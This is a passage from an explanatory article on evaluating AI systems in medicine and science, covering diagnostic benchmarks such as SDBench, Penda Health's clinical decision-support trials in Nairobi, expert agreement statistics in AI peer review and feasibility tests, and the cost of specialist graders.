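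The scores fit that explanation, but they would look the same if physicians had used GPT-4 sensibly and it couldn't help much, since copying its answers word for word would have earned them about 42%. Deference also fits badly with the earlier diagnostic trial. GPT-4 scored 92% there, so physicians who deferred to it should have scored close to that, but those who used it scored 76%. The physicians also weren't given o1-preview, so the gap between 41% and 89% doesn't show how they would do with a much stronger assistant.

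### How far the task was from emergency care

Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey thought the press release went too far in claiming that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The task was to offer a second opinion on paper. Brodeur and colleagues make a similar point in the article, writing that emergency decisions often depend on who needs care first, where to send the patient and what to do immediately, rather than on diagnostic accuracy.

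The model and the physicians both worked from text alone, which made the comparison even but took away information that physicians normally rely on. Rodman told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that he examines patients and hears the hesitation in their voices, and that models are not good at those parts of diagnosis. The 50% and 55% at triage therefore probably understate what the two physicians could have done in person. The model also depended on nurses and doctors who had already asked the questions, chosen the tests and written up the results.

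In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026), Rodman doubted that the model would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. Hindsight grading might also be harder for such a patient, who could leave with several diagnoses that specialists would rank differently.

Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation methods exemplary, which seems fair for the emergency room experiment. The experiment's main weakness as a test of safety is its small size. Xing noted that the article doesn't analyze which patients the model fails, so its errors might be concentrated among elderly people or those who don't speak English. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis in 25 patients, too few to divide by age and language. Checking for such patterns would take many more patients, and two attending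 physicians would have to read each patient's complete medical record before grading any lists.

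## Confirmed diagnoses and patient outcomes in place of expert opinion

A developer can test an AI on cases in which a hospital has already confirmed and published the diagnosis, as Microsoft did, and so avoid the record-reading that the Boston study required. Another option is to find out whether patients got better instead of asking experts to judge their care. A chain of clinics in Nairobi did this by telephoning its patients.

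### A published case, released piece by piece

Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Doctors present these cases to colleagues for teaching, and each ends with the confirmed diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark and a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. *Science* published the study on October 22, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

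A doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient. In one case, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics have not helped. The diagnostician can ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis. Only one final answer counts, whereas the Boston physicians could list five possibilities.

A language model called the Gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini) supplies the information. It has the whole case file, including the diagnosis, and follows rules that physicians devised. It gives a test result only if the diagnostician orders that particular test, refuses vague requests, and doesn't interpret results.

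No published case has a result for every test a doctor might order. In early trials the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when a result was missing, but this revealed to the diagnostician that the test did not lead toward the diagnosis. Microsoft then had the Gatekeeper invent realistic results that fit the rest of the case, with no sign that they were invented. Some of the evidence leading to a real patient's diagnosis is therefore made up.

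A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses, both real and invented, for hints and for results that nobody had ordered. They flagged eight, but after discussion decided that none had given away the diagnosis. Doctors in the study averaged 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case, so if 8 in 508 is the typical rate, about 20% of their cases would contain at least one flawed response. Even with no leaks found in 508 responses, the true leak rate could be as high as about 0.6%, which would mean a leak in roughly one case in thirteen. Leaks that rare couldn't produce a large gap between doctors and AI systems, especially as both used the same Gatekeeper.

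The reviewers could not check whether an invented result matched what the real patient's test would have shown. A model that has been given the diagnosis may invent clearer results than a laboratory would return, which would help whoever orders the most unusual tests.

### Scoring the diagnosis

Two doctors can describe the same disease in different words, so a second model, the Judge (OpenAI's o3), compares each final diagnosis with the published one and scores it on a five-point rubric that physicians wrote. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. A 4 means the main disease is right and a missing detail would leave treatment largely unchanged. A diagnosis that scores 3 contains a mistake that would change the tests or the patient's outlook.

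To check the Judge, Microsoft's own physicians graded 112 diagnoses, one by a doctor and one by the most accurate version of MAI-DxO for each of the 56 newest cases. They disagreed with the Judge on five, and in four of those they thought its grade was too strict. Kappa was 0.87 for the doctors' diagnoses and 0.70 for MAI-DxO's. Most of MAI-DxO's diagnoses were correct, which raises the agreement expected by chance and so lowers kappa. The two kappas are consistent with two disagreements among the doctors' 56 diagnoses and three among MAI-DxO's, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the system's answers were harder to grade.

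HealthBench's physicians, who had no confirmed answer to refer to, reached a kappa of only about 0.38 with each other. The comparison is rough because Microsoft measured agreement between physicians and a model, but a known diagnosis makes grading much easier. It also leaves physicians with less to grade. Nori and colleagues ran 15 off-the-shelf models on the test's 304 cases, producing 4,560 diagnoses, and physicians needed to grade only the 112.

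### Accuracy and test costs

MAI-DxO is a way of prompting one existing language model to play all five doctors on a panel. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, the second picks the tests that would best separate them, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors.

A case costs $300 per physician visit plus the price of each test. A language model estimates each test's price by matching the order to a billing code, and the code to a price in a large US health system's 2023 list.

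| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. MAI-DxO did about as well on those 56 as on the full set. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorization can't explain much of its score.

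MAI-DxO mainly reduced the cost of o3's diagnoses. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 treated a reaction to antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO generated a question about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795. Nori and colleagues found the reason for the difference by reading the cases, because the scores alone wouldn't have explained it.

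SDBench adds up the cost of every test, so no panel of experts has to decide in advance which ones are needless. This also answers part of the objection to the rubric for the Boston management cases. But price is a poor guide to harm, because a cheap test can be painful or risky. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their costs leave out invasiveness, discomfort and waiting time.

### What the doctors were allowed to use

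The 21 physicians practised in the US or UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Nori and colleagues barred them from search engines, language models and all other online sources, because the journal's cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. That left the doctors without tools they use every day. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, and the best physician got 41% right.

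The *Science* version includes physicians who could use textbooks and internet searches. A Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, says they were right 36% of the time, compared with 22% for generalists without reference materials and 83% for MAI-DxO. Revell (2026), *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, claims the system was more than twice as accurate, which fits the 36% figure. If the two groups of doctors were otherwise similar, reference materials closed 14 points of a 61-point gap, so it was fair to criticize the preprint for banning searches, but the ban explains only a small part of the system's lead.

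A stronger complaint, which 박 attributes to TechCrunch, is that the doctors were internists and general practitioners, while a hospital would give such cases to specialists or a team. All of the preprint's physicians were generalists. Nori and colleagues accept that a primary care doctor who suspected an unusual cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist instead of finishing the work-up. They ask whether an AI system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. To test it against teams, Microsoft would have to recruit them but would not need new graders, because it could score a team's answers against the published diagnoses as easily as one doctor's.

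The choice of cases is a more serious limitation. All 304 patients had a condition worth publishing, and none was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test can't show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a rare disease in someone who doesn't have one. Suppose that one clinic patient in 1,000 has such a disease, that the system recognises 83% of them, and that it wrongly suspects one in 2% of everybody else. It would raise about 24 false alarms for every correct diagnosis. The 2% is invented, and SDBench can't be used to measure the real rate.

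Microsoft also tried the system on records of patients admitted from US emergency rooms. It was right in 80% of cases, against 47% for physicians, 박 reports. These illnesses should be more ordinary, although admitted patients are still sicker than most people who come to an emergency room. The lower test costs are estimates from a controlled simulation, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital in the Boston study.

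### Cases from ordinary hospital records

Hospital records contain far more diagnoses than journals publish. Dyke Ferber, Jakob Kather and their colleagues used 574 emergency department cases to test MIRA, an AI agent that works inside an isolated electronic health record system. MIRA takes the history by chatting with a second agent, which plays the patient and gives answers that match the clinical notes, according to Nature Asia. MIRA can choose from more than 85,000 options when ordering tests. TU Dresden (2026), where Kather's team works, reports that MIRA performed at the level of physicians and diagnosed more accurately than the comparison group in some areas.

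This test is closer to daily practice than a set of teaching cases, but it included only patients with a clear answer, each with a single diagnosis from a list of eight. Many emergency patients have several illnesses or a pain that nobody ever explains, and an answer key can't include them until someone determines the correct answer.

MIRA also prepared treatment decisions, which are harder to grade from a record. The notes show what the hospital did for the patient and perhaps how the patient fared. They don't show what would have happened under another treatment, so a grader has to rely on a guideline or on judgment to assess MIRA's plan. To grade the plans on facts alone, researchers would have to treat some patients with the system's help and others without it, and compare the results.

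### Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to GPT-4o as they work. The tool shows a green mark for no concern and a yellow mark for moderate concern. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can overrule it.

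In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 39,849 visits, though its two comparison groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

To judge the quality of care, 108 physicians from around the world, 29 of them Kenyan, read the notes of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They didn't know which clinicians had the tool. They rated four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits. The error rates in the table are calculated from the published reductions.

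| Aspect of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with it | Relative reduction | Kappa between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 0.26 |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 0.22 |

The kappas are low even though Korom and colleagues gave the physicians agreed examples of every score, trained them by video call and held regular office hours. The notes contained no confirmed diagnosis, so the physicians had to decide for themselves whether the clinical officer had been right.

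Random disagreement of this kind makes a real improvement harder to detect, but the physicians still found one. Part of it could have come from a systematic bias. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study, notes in the group using it had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A reviewer who sees only the notes can't tell whether the officer forgot to ask a question or asked it and didn't write it down. Better record-keeping therefore probably explains some of the 32% reduction in history-taking errors.

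Patients' own reports would not have this bias. Penda calls patients eight days after a visit to ask how they feel. It heard back from about 39% of those in the study. In the group with the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How many patients an outcome needs

A standard formula gives the number of patients per group that a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, at the usual 5% significance level:

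n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.043 and p₂ = 0.038, n is about 24,400. Halving the difference between p₁ and p₂ roughly quadruples the number of patients, because the formula divides by the square of that difference.

| What the study compares | Without the tool | With the tool | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients not feeling better, if the tool halved the rate | 4.3% | 2.15% | 1,100 |
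| Patients not feeling better, if it cut the rate by a quarter | 4.3% | 3.2% | 4,900 |
| Patients not feeling better, as reported | 4.3% | 3.8% | 24,400 |
| Treatment errors, as physicians judged them | 57% | 49% | 750 |

Two groups of 24,400 total 48,800 patients, nearly nine times the 5,666 visits that physicians reviewed. Korom and colleagues had answers from about 15,200 patients. If the true difference equaled the one they observed, they had about a one-in-three chance of detecting it, and they state that the study was too small to detect an effect of this size. At the same response rate, collecting 48,800 answers would take about 127,000 visits, or roughly eight months at the study's pace.

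Even that figure is too low, because the formula treats patients as independent. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. In a later trial of the tool, researchers assumed that this multiplies the required sample size by 1.5, which would raise the requirement here to about 36,600 patients per group.

Expert review requires a much smaller sample than telephone calls. It would have taken only 1,500 reviews to detect the improvement in treatment that the physicians saw. Calls would be cheaper only if each answered call cost less than about a thirtieth of a physician's review, which may be possible in some places because anyone can make the call. But the two methods measure different things. The physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet around 96% of patients felt better within eight days. Many of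 the errors must have been harmless, harmful only later, or not errors at all.

Judging care by patients' behaviour can also reward the wrong treatment. Of the patients a reviewer thought had received an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A developer who trained an AI system to keep patients from going elsewhere might end up with one that prescribes unnecessary antibiotics.

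### The randomized trial

The error reductions made news well beyond Kenya, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial that followed immediately, with patient outcomes as its main measure. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the analysis.

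The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The direction reversed because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without. Neither comparison is conclusive. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

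Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that the tool would halve failures, from 2% to 1%. The results make an effect that large unlikely, but a developer choosing between two versions of a model would usually need to detect a much smaller difference.

The experts again saw an improvement when they reviewed the documentation of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 70% higher with the tool. This is the second time that physicians' ratings of the notes have differed from what happened to patients. The tool may mainly improve the notes, or its benefits may come later than two weeks. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant in whom a clinical officer heard a heart murmur that she says she would have missed without AI Consult. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the referral, the child might well have seemed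 fine for the next 14 days, and the visit would have counted as a success in the trial.

Differences in how clinicians used the tool may also matter. In the earlier study, Penda coached clinicians, showed them how they ranked against colleagues, and cut the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert from around 40% to 20%. The trial offered no such incentives. Experts who examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial found that clinicians had fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. A patient's recovery depends on both the model's advice and what the clinician does with it, so outcomes alone can't distinguish bad advice from good advice that wasn't followed.

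Judging the outcome still required some expertise. Treatment failure included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, and someone had to decide whether a patient's return was related to the first visit. Two of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed each reported event, and a third broke any ties. This took much less work than reading every record, because most patients reported no events.

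### Rare harms

Patient outcomes are least useful for measuring the most serious harms, because those harms are rare. In the trial, 17 patients without the tool (0.37%) and 14 with it (0.30%) died or were hospitalized. If that difference were real, detecting it would take about 116,000 patients per group by the same formula. Agweyu and colleagues had two outside academics calculate the size of a larger trial, and also concluded that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. They decided not to extend the trial.

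Experts can find dangerous advice in far smaller samples because they don't have to wait for it to hurt anyone. The trial's panel rated 42 of the 1,000 red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 of those as plainly so. If clinicians fully followed bad alerts as often as good ones, they acted on about eight of the 42. That is too few to show up in the failure rates, especially since most such decisions would do no lasting damage. The ratings are still opinions, though, and the physicians reviewing Penda's notes had shown only slight to fair agreement about what counts as an error.

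Interpreting a death also requires someone to read the record. Korom and colleagues describe one death in each group. A young adult with chest pain and a racing heart died after seeing a clinician who didn't have access to AI Consult, which had been running silently in the background and had raised several red alerts. In the other group, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. The tool had recommended oxygen, but no one knows whether the clinician saw the recommendation.

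## Judging research claims when the second specialist is hard to find

For new research questions, nobody may have run the experiment yet. The Boston graders and the Nairobi clinics could find out what had happened to a patient, but here a developer has to rely on people who know the topic well enough to judge an answer. A team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found how few such people there can be when it built a test of whether AI systems can recognize feasible scientific claims.

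### Claims too narrow for a colleague

For *SFBench*, Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) recruited ten materials scientists to write 197 claims about lithium-ion batteries, aerospace alloys, thin-film semiconductors and a family of superconductors called A15. A claim is feasible if a skilled team with enough resources could achieve it using today's science and technology. The experts scored each claim from −2 (95% confident that it's infeasible) to +2 (95% confident that it's feasible) and explained their reasoning. One claim, about superconducting alloys of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum, scored −2 because iron, cobalt and nickel are magnetic at the temperature in question, and magnetism tends to destroy this kind of superconductivity.

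The team expected a superconductor specialist to struggle with alloys, so it recruited at least two experts for each sub-field. But the experts tended to write claims about their own narrow topics, which made a colleague in the same sub-field less likely to know enough to judge them with confidence. The team had to ask for claims that another expert could reasonably assess. The experts also struggled to evaluate claims that a language model drafted for them to edit, until the team gave the model a technical biography of each expert and limited its drafts to that expert's area.

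The team ran into this availability limit in sub-fields it had chosen partly because they were mature enough for experts to agree. Two specialists in a newer field would probably share even less knowledge.

The writers were looking for claims that language models found hard but other experts could judge. This also changed what the test measures, because it discouraged the narrowest claims, where an AI system's answer would be hardest to check. A high score shows that a model does well where two specialists' knowledge overlaps, but it is much weaker evidence about questions that only one of them could answer.

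The writers also found it easier to write difficult claims that were infeasible than difficult ones that were feasible. For example, they could increase the share of one element until an alloy became brittle, then describe a use that needed a ductile material. New feasible claims tended to be either obviously feasible or impossible to agree on without an experiment.

A second expert scored every claim. If one expert's score was positive and the other's negative, the writer revised the wording, could change the score, and sent the claim back to be scored again. Weighted kappa rose from 0.56 to 0.74. This version of kappa compares squared differences between scores:

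weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

The claims are spread roughly evenly over the five scores, so the average squared gap between two experts' scores would be about 4 by chance. A kappa of 0.56 therefore means a typical gap of about 1.3 points, and 0.74 means a gap of about 1 point. Some of the improvement came from clearer wording, but the writers had also read their colleague's objections before rescoring, so two experts working separately would probably have a kappa below 0.74.

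Costello and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 without web search. Newer models did better, but all three agreed with the answer key less than the experts agreed with each other. The answer key was the experts' own scores, so there is no separate figure for human accuracy. Each model gave similar scores across three runs (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.81 and 0.91), so a model can judge feasibility consistently without being very accurate. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and current models with web access may do considerably better.

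### Two scientists and 908 criticisms

In a much larger study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They chose only papers that had public peer reviews and a public early manuscript, and for which they could recruit a scientist from the right subfield. For each paper, they split the reviews from up to three of the journal's reviewers into individual criticisms by hand. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each added up to five criticisms per paper, with access to the manuscript, supplementary files and any code.

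Kim and colleagues recruited their 45 scientists by cold email, sent each a list of ten papers, and asked which ones they felt qualified to judge. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, then rated the significance of the correct ones on a three-level scale. For those rated at least marginally significant, they also decided whether the evidence was sufficient. They spent 469 hours on about 3,900 assessments, or roughly seven minutes each.

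Even a scientist from the right subfield may not know every method in a paper. One scientist wrote about three of Gemini's criticisms, "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable."

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently judged the 908 criticisms. The two scientists agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.28. They both judged 743 criticisms correct and 36 incorrect, and disagreed on 129. Of the 165 criticisms that at least one scientist judged incorrect, only 22% were judged incorrect by both.

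Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.82, and they call the agreement almost perfect. Kappa puts chance agreement at about 80%, which is how often two people would agree if they accepted criticisms at random at the scientists' usual rates, while AC1 puts it at about 20%. The 0.82 reasonably describes how often the scientists agreed. But as with the suggested tests in the Boston study, high overall agreement doesn't show that graders can identify the few bad items, and here the scientists mostly rejected different criticisms.

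The specialists agreed even less about significance, giving the same rating to 59.9% of the criticisms that both considered correct. They agreed on all three judgments for only 49% of the 908 criticisms. They had no training or guided practice, so clearer instructions might have helped.

The way a criticism was written may also have affected whether the scientists agreed on its correctness. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.47 for the AI systems' criticisms but 0.12 for those from the journal's reviewers. The AI systems had to quote the passage they objected to and explain the problem, which gave the scientists something specific to check. The human reviewers wrote more freely, and two readers could easily interpret a vague remark differently.

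### How the AI reviews compared

The scientists also chose the best and worst human review of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Average significance (0–2) | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
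| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human is statistically significant. The AI systems made more mistakes than the best reviewer but concentrated on more important issues, probably partly because they were told to raise no more than five points and leave out minor ones. Human reviews contained almost nine points on average. Asking for only the five best points should raise their average quality, although Kim and colleagues describe the cap as a stricter bar for AI. The scientists could also tell which reviews came from AI.

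Many of the AI systems' weaknesses took a specialist to notice. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The details were missing, but the expert explained that researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such details internally and aren't expected to publish them. A capable scientist from another field could have confirmed the omission and graded the criticism as good.

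Human reviews would also make a poor answer key. Only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms had a match in another's review of the same paper. About a quarter of the AI systems' criticisms matched none from any human reviewer. A grader who accepted only the points in the human reviews would have rejected all of these, although the scientists rated 82% of them correct.

### Predicting where two experts will split

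If a language model could predict which criticisms two scientists would disagree about, a developer could ask the second scientist to review only those. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on this task. For each of the 908 criticisms, the model had to choose one of ten outcomes, such as both scientists calling the criticism correct but disagreeing about its significance.

Claude Opus 4.7 chose the right outcome 44.3% of the time, GPT-5.4 30.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 29.0%. Random guessing would get 10%, but the most common outcome was correct 32.8% of the time, so always choosing it would have beaten both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

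GPT-5.4 tended to predict that experts would agree when it found a fact in the paper that seemed to settle the matter. In a study of blazars (galaxies whose jets point towards Earth), it confidently dismissed a criticism because the paper used a different formula from the one the reviewer named. One expert agreed, but the other thought the reviewer's broader concern was sound. GPT-5.4 also wrongly predicted that the experts would disagree about a reviewer's doubts over the clinical value of a test whose positive results were right only 1.7% of the time. Both experts sided with the reviewer.

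The models did better at judging the criticisms themselves, matching a scientist's verdict about as often as the second scientist did. But they agreed with one another about significance 85–89% of the time and with the scientists only 54–65% of the time. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that a second specialist would agree. GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 criticisms that both scientists had rejected. Ten of the 13 were written by AI, usually in precise technical language.

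### How agreement can fall below zero

In a smaller study, two experts' scores for the overall quality of research plans showed no reliable agreement. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single expert's score was −0.15. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked six models to plan a search for a set of genes whose activity would predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Twelve of the 21 plans came from AI agents that could use a package of research instructions and tools published by the authors' company. Both experts scored every plan from 1 to 7 without knowing how it was produced.

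The ICC is meant to be a share of the variation in scores, and a share can't be negative. But researchers have to estimate it from the scores they have, and the estimate can fall below zero. For two graders, its simplest version is

ICC = (B − W) / (B + W)

where B is twice the variance of the answers' average scores and W is half the mean squared gap between the two graders. If the answers are all equally good, their averages differ only because of grader error. B and W then tend to be about equal, and chance decides which is larger. Here is an invented example:

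| Plan | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mean square between plans (B) is 0.25 and the mean square within plans (W) is 0.30, so the intraclass correlation (ICC) is about −0.09, even though the experts agree exactly on two plans and never differ by more than one point.

Yao and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the formula, but their result looks similar. Their experts were only 0.67 points apart on average. With just 21 plans, an ICC estimate of −0.15 has a 95% range of roughly −0.5 to 0.3. This makes good agreement unlikely, but it doesn't show that the experts had opposite standards. The ICC for the average of both experts' scores was even lower, at −0.36, because the formula for averaging two graders roughly doubles a small negative value.

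The plans may have been too similar to tell apart, or the experts may have valued different things. Adding a few plans with serious mistakes would help distinguish these explanations. If both experts marked those plans down, that would suggest they can at least recognize a bad plan.

In either case, the scores were too noisy to show whether the package helped. Plans made with it scored 0.39 points higher on average, which is less than the typical gap between the two experts and could be due to chance. Yao and colleagues also didn't check whether any of the proposed genes would predict a patient's response. An expert could give a high score to a well-organized plan that leads to a useless set of genes.

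### Asking the authors of the paper

Another approach is to ask the people who know most about a particular question. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, invited the researchers who wrote 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to judge AI-generated hypotheses. The models were given the background and central puzzle of each paper but not the researchers' own hypotheses. 6,749 scientists took part, or about one for every 18 papers. They rated the hypotheses on novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and on how willing they would be to adopt them.

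Three AI judges then rated the ideas using the same instructions. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any of the three quality measures. The AI judges gave most ideas similar, moderately high scores.

The AI judges clearly couldn't replace the authors, but the low correlations don't show how much of the disagreement was due to AI error. If a scientist's ratings had a reliability of 0.4, for example, even a judge that knew every idea's true quality would correlate with them at only about 0.63, the square root of 0.4. Measuring the reliability would take a second person who knew the topic as well as the author. Bao and colleagues instead used reviews of conference papers as a benchmark. When reviewers compared two submissions, they preferred the same one 61% of the time, but those were different people doing a different task.

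Authors also have a stake in the question. They rated ideas that resembled their own as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and they were more willing to adopt them. They may have been right, since they had already chosen the hypothesis they considered most promising. But they might also undervalue a good idea unlike their own, and few other people could notice.

Researchers can miss errors even in AI answers about their own papers. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, watched ten scientists check such answers. The scientists readily noticed incorrect and incomplete statements, but a list of 20 common error types seemed to help them find subtler fabrications and citation errors they had missed. The study was too small to show how often this happens.

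### What an experiment can settle

Some evidence suggests that checking claims now holds up research more than producing them does. In the survey mentioned at the start, scientists described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), who report the survey in *AI in Science*, conclude that bottlenecks are moving to later stages of research. But the survey relies on scientists' own impressions, and a backlog could come from a shortage of laboratory time or money as easily as from a shortage of people able to judge the ideas.

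OpenAI's usage data hint that expertise matters too. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. But following up includes asking for clarification or revisions, and the data leave out any checking scientists did elsewhere.

How much a specialist is needed depends on what would settle the claim. The examples below come from the studies above.

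| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| A paper on air pollution ignores a known bias in its models | Reading the methods section, which describes a correction |
| The code released with a paper samples data about 2 times a second, not 800 | Reading or running the code |
| A particular alloy is a superconductor | Making it, cooling it and measuring its resistance |
| A set of genes predicts who will respond to immunotherapy | Testing it on data from other patients |
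| Leaving out certain details is a serious fault in a particle physics paper | The judgment of particle physicists |
| A hypothesis is novel and worth pursuing | The judgment of people who work on that question |

A careful reader with some scientific training could settle the first two claims in an afternoon. Testing the alloy requires a laboratory, but anyone who can read the measurements could then grade an AI system's prediction. The claim about the genes would be easy to test if a hospital had already collected suitable data. Otherwise, researchers might have to follow new patients for years.

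One successful attempt to make an alloy proves that it is feasible if others can repeat it, but a failed attempt may only mean that the team did something wrong. With written arguments, it is easier to make the case against a claim. Costello and colleagues' experts accepted one sound reason as a complete case against a claim, but they expected an explanation of why something was feasible to cover every aspect they considered crucial. For now, specialists are therefore most useful for ruling claims out, and experiments for confirming them.

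Some questions of judgment can be tested. If a reviewer objects that a study left out an important control, the authors can add it and see whether their conclusion changes. Novelty is harder to test, because a literature search can find an earlier version of an idea but can't rule out that someone in the field already tried it and gave up. That knowledge, like the unpublished laboratory results behind some exam questions, may exist only in a few people's memories.

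Faster laboratories would make it practical to test more claims. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes a San Francisco start-up, Capable, that announced it could go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs, and the others include rapid synthesis, quality control, and tests in cells and mice. A developer with such a laboratory could grade a model's drug designs the next day without asking a second chemist, but only on how the drugs behaved in those cells and mice.

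## What expert grading costs and how many experts there are

When no experiment or patient record can show whether an answer is right, a developer has to pay specialists to judge it. Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit physicians, scientists and lawyers and sell their work to AI companies. Scale started out paying people in low-income countries pennies per task to label images, according to *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025). Developers turned to people with PhDs once models could reason through hard problems. Besides grading, these experts write questions, ideal answers and rubrics, and correct a model's attempts, according to Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*.

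### Hourly pay

Recruiters advertise rates in listings such as Mercor's *Medical Expert*, *Physician (Generalist)* and *Healthcare Expert*, the last of which is for international physicians. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares advertised rates across platforms, and the job board also has an individual listing, *Geophysics Expert*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites rates that Bloomberg found. Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation* collects what physicians say they earned.

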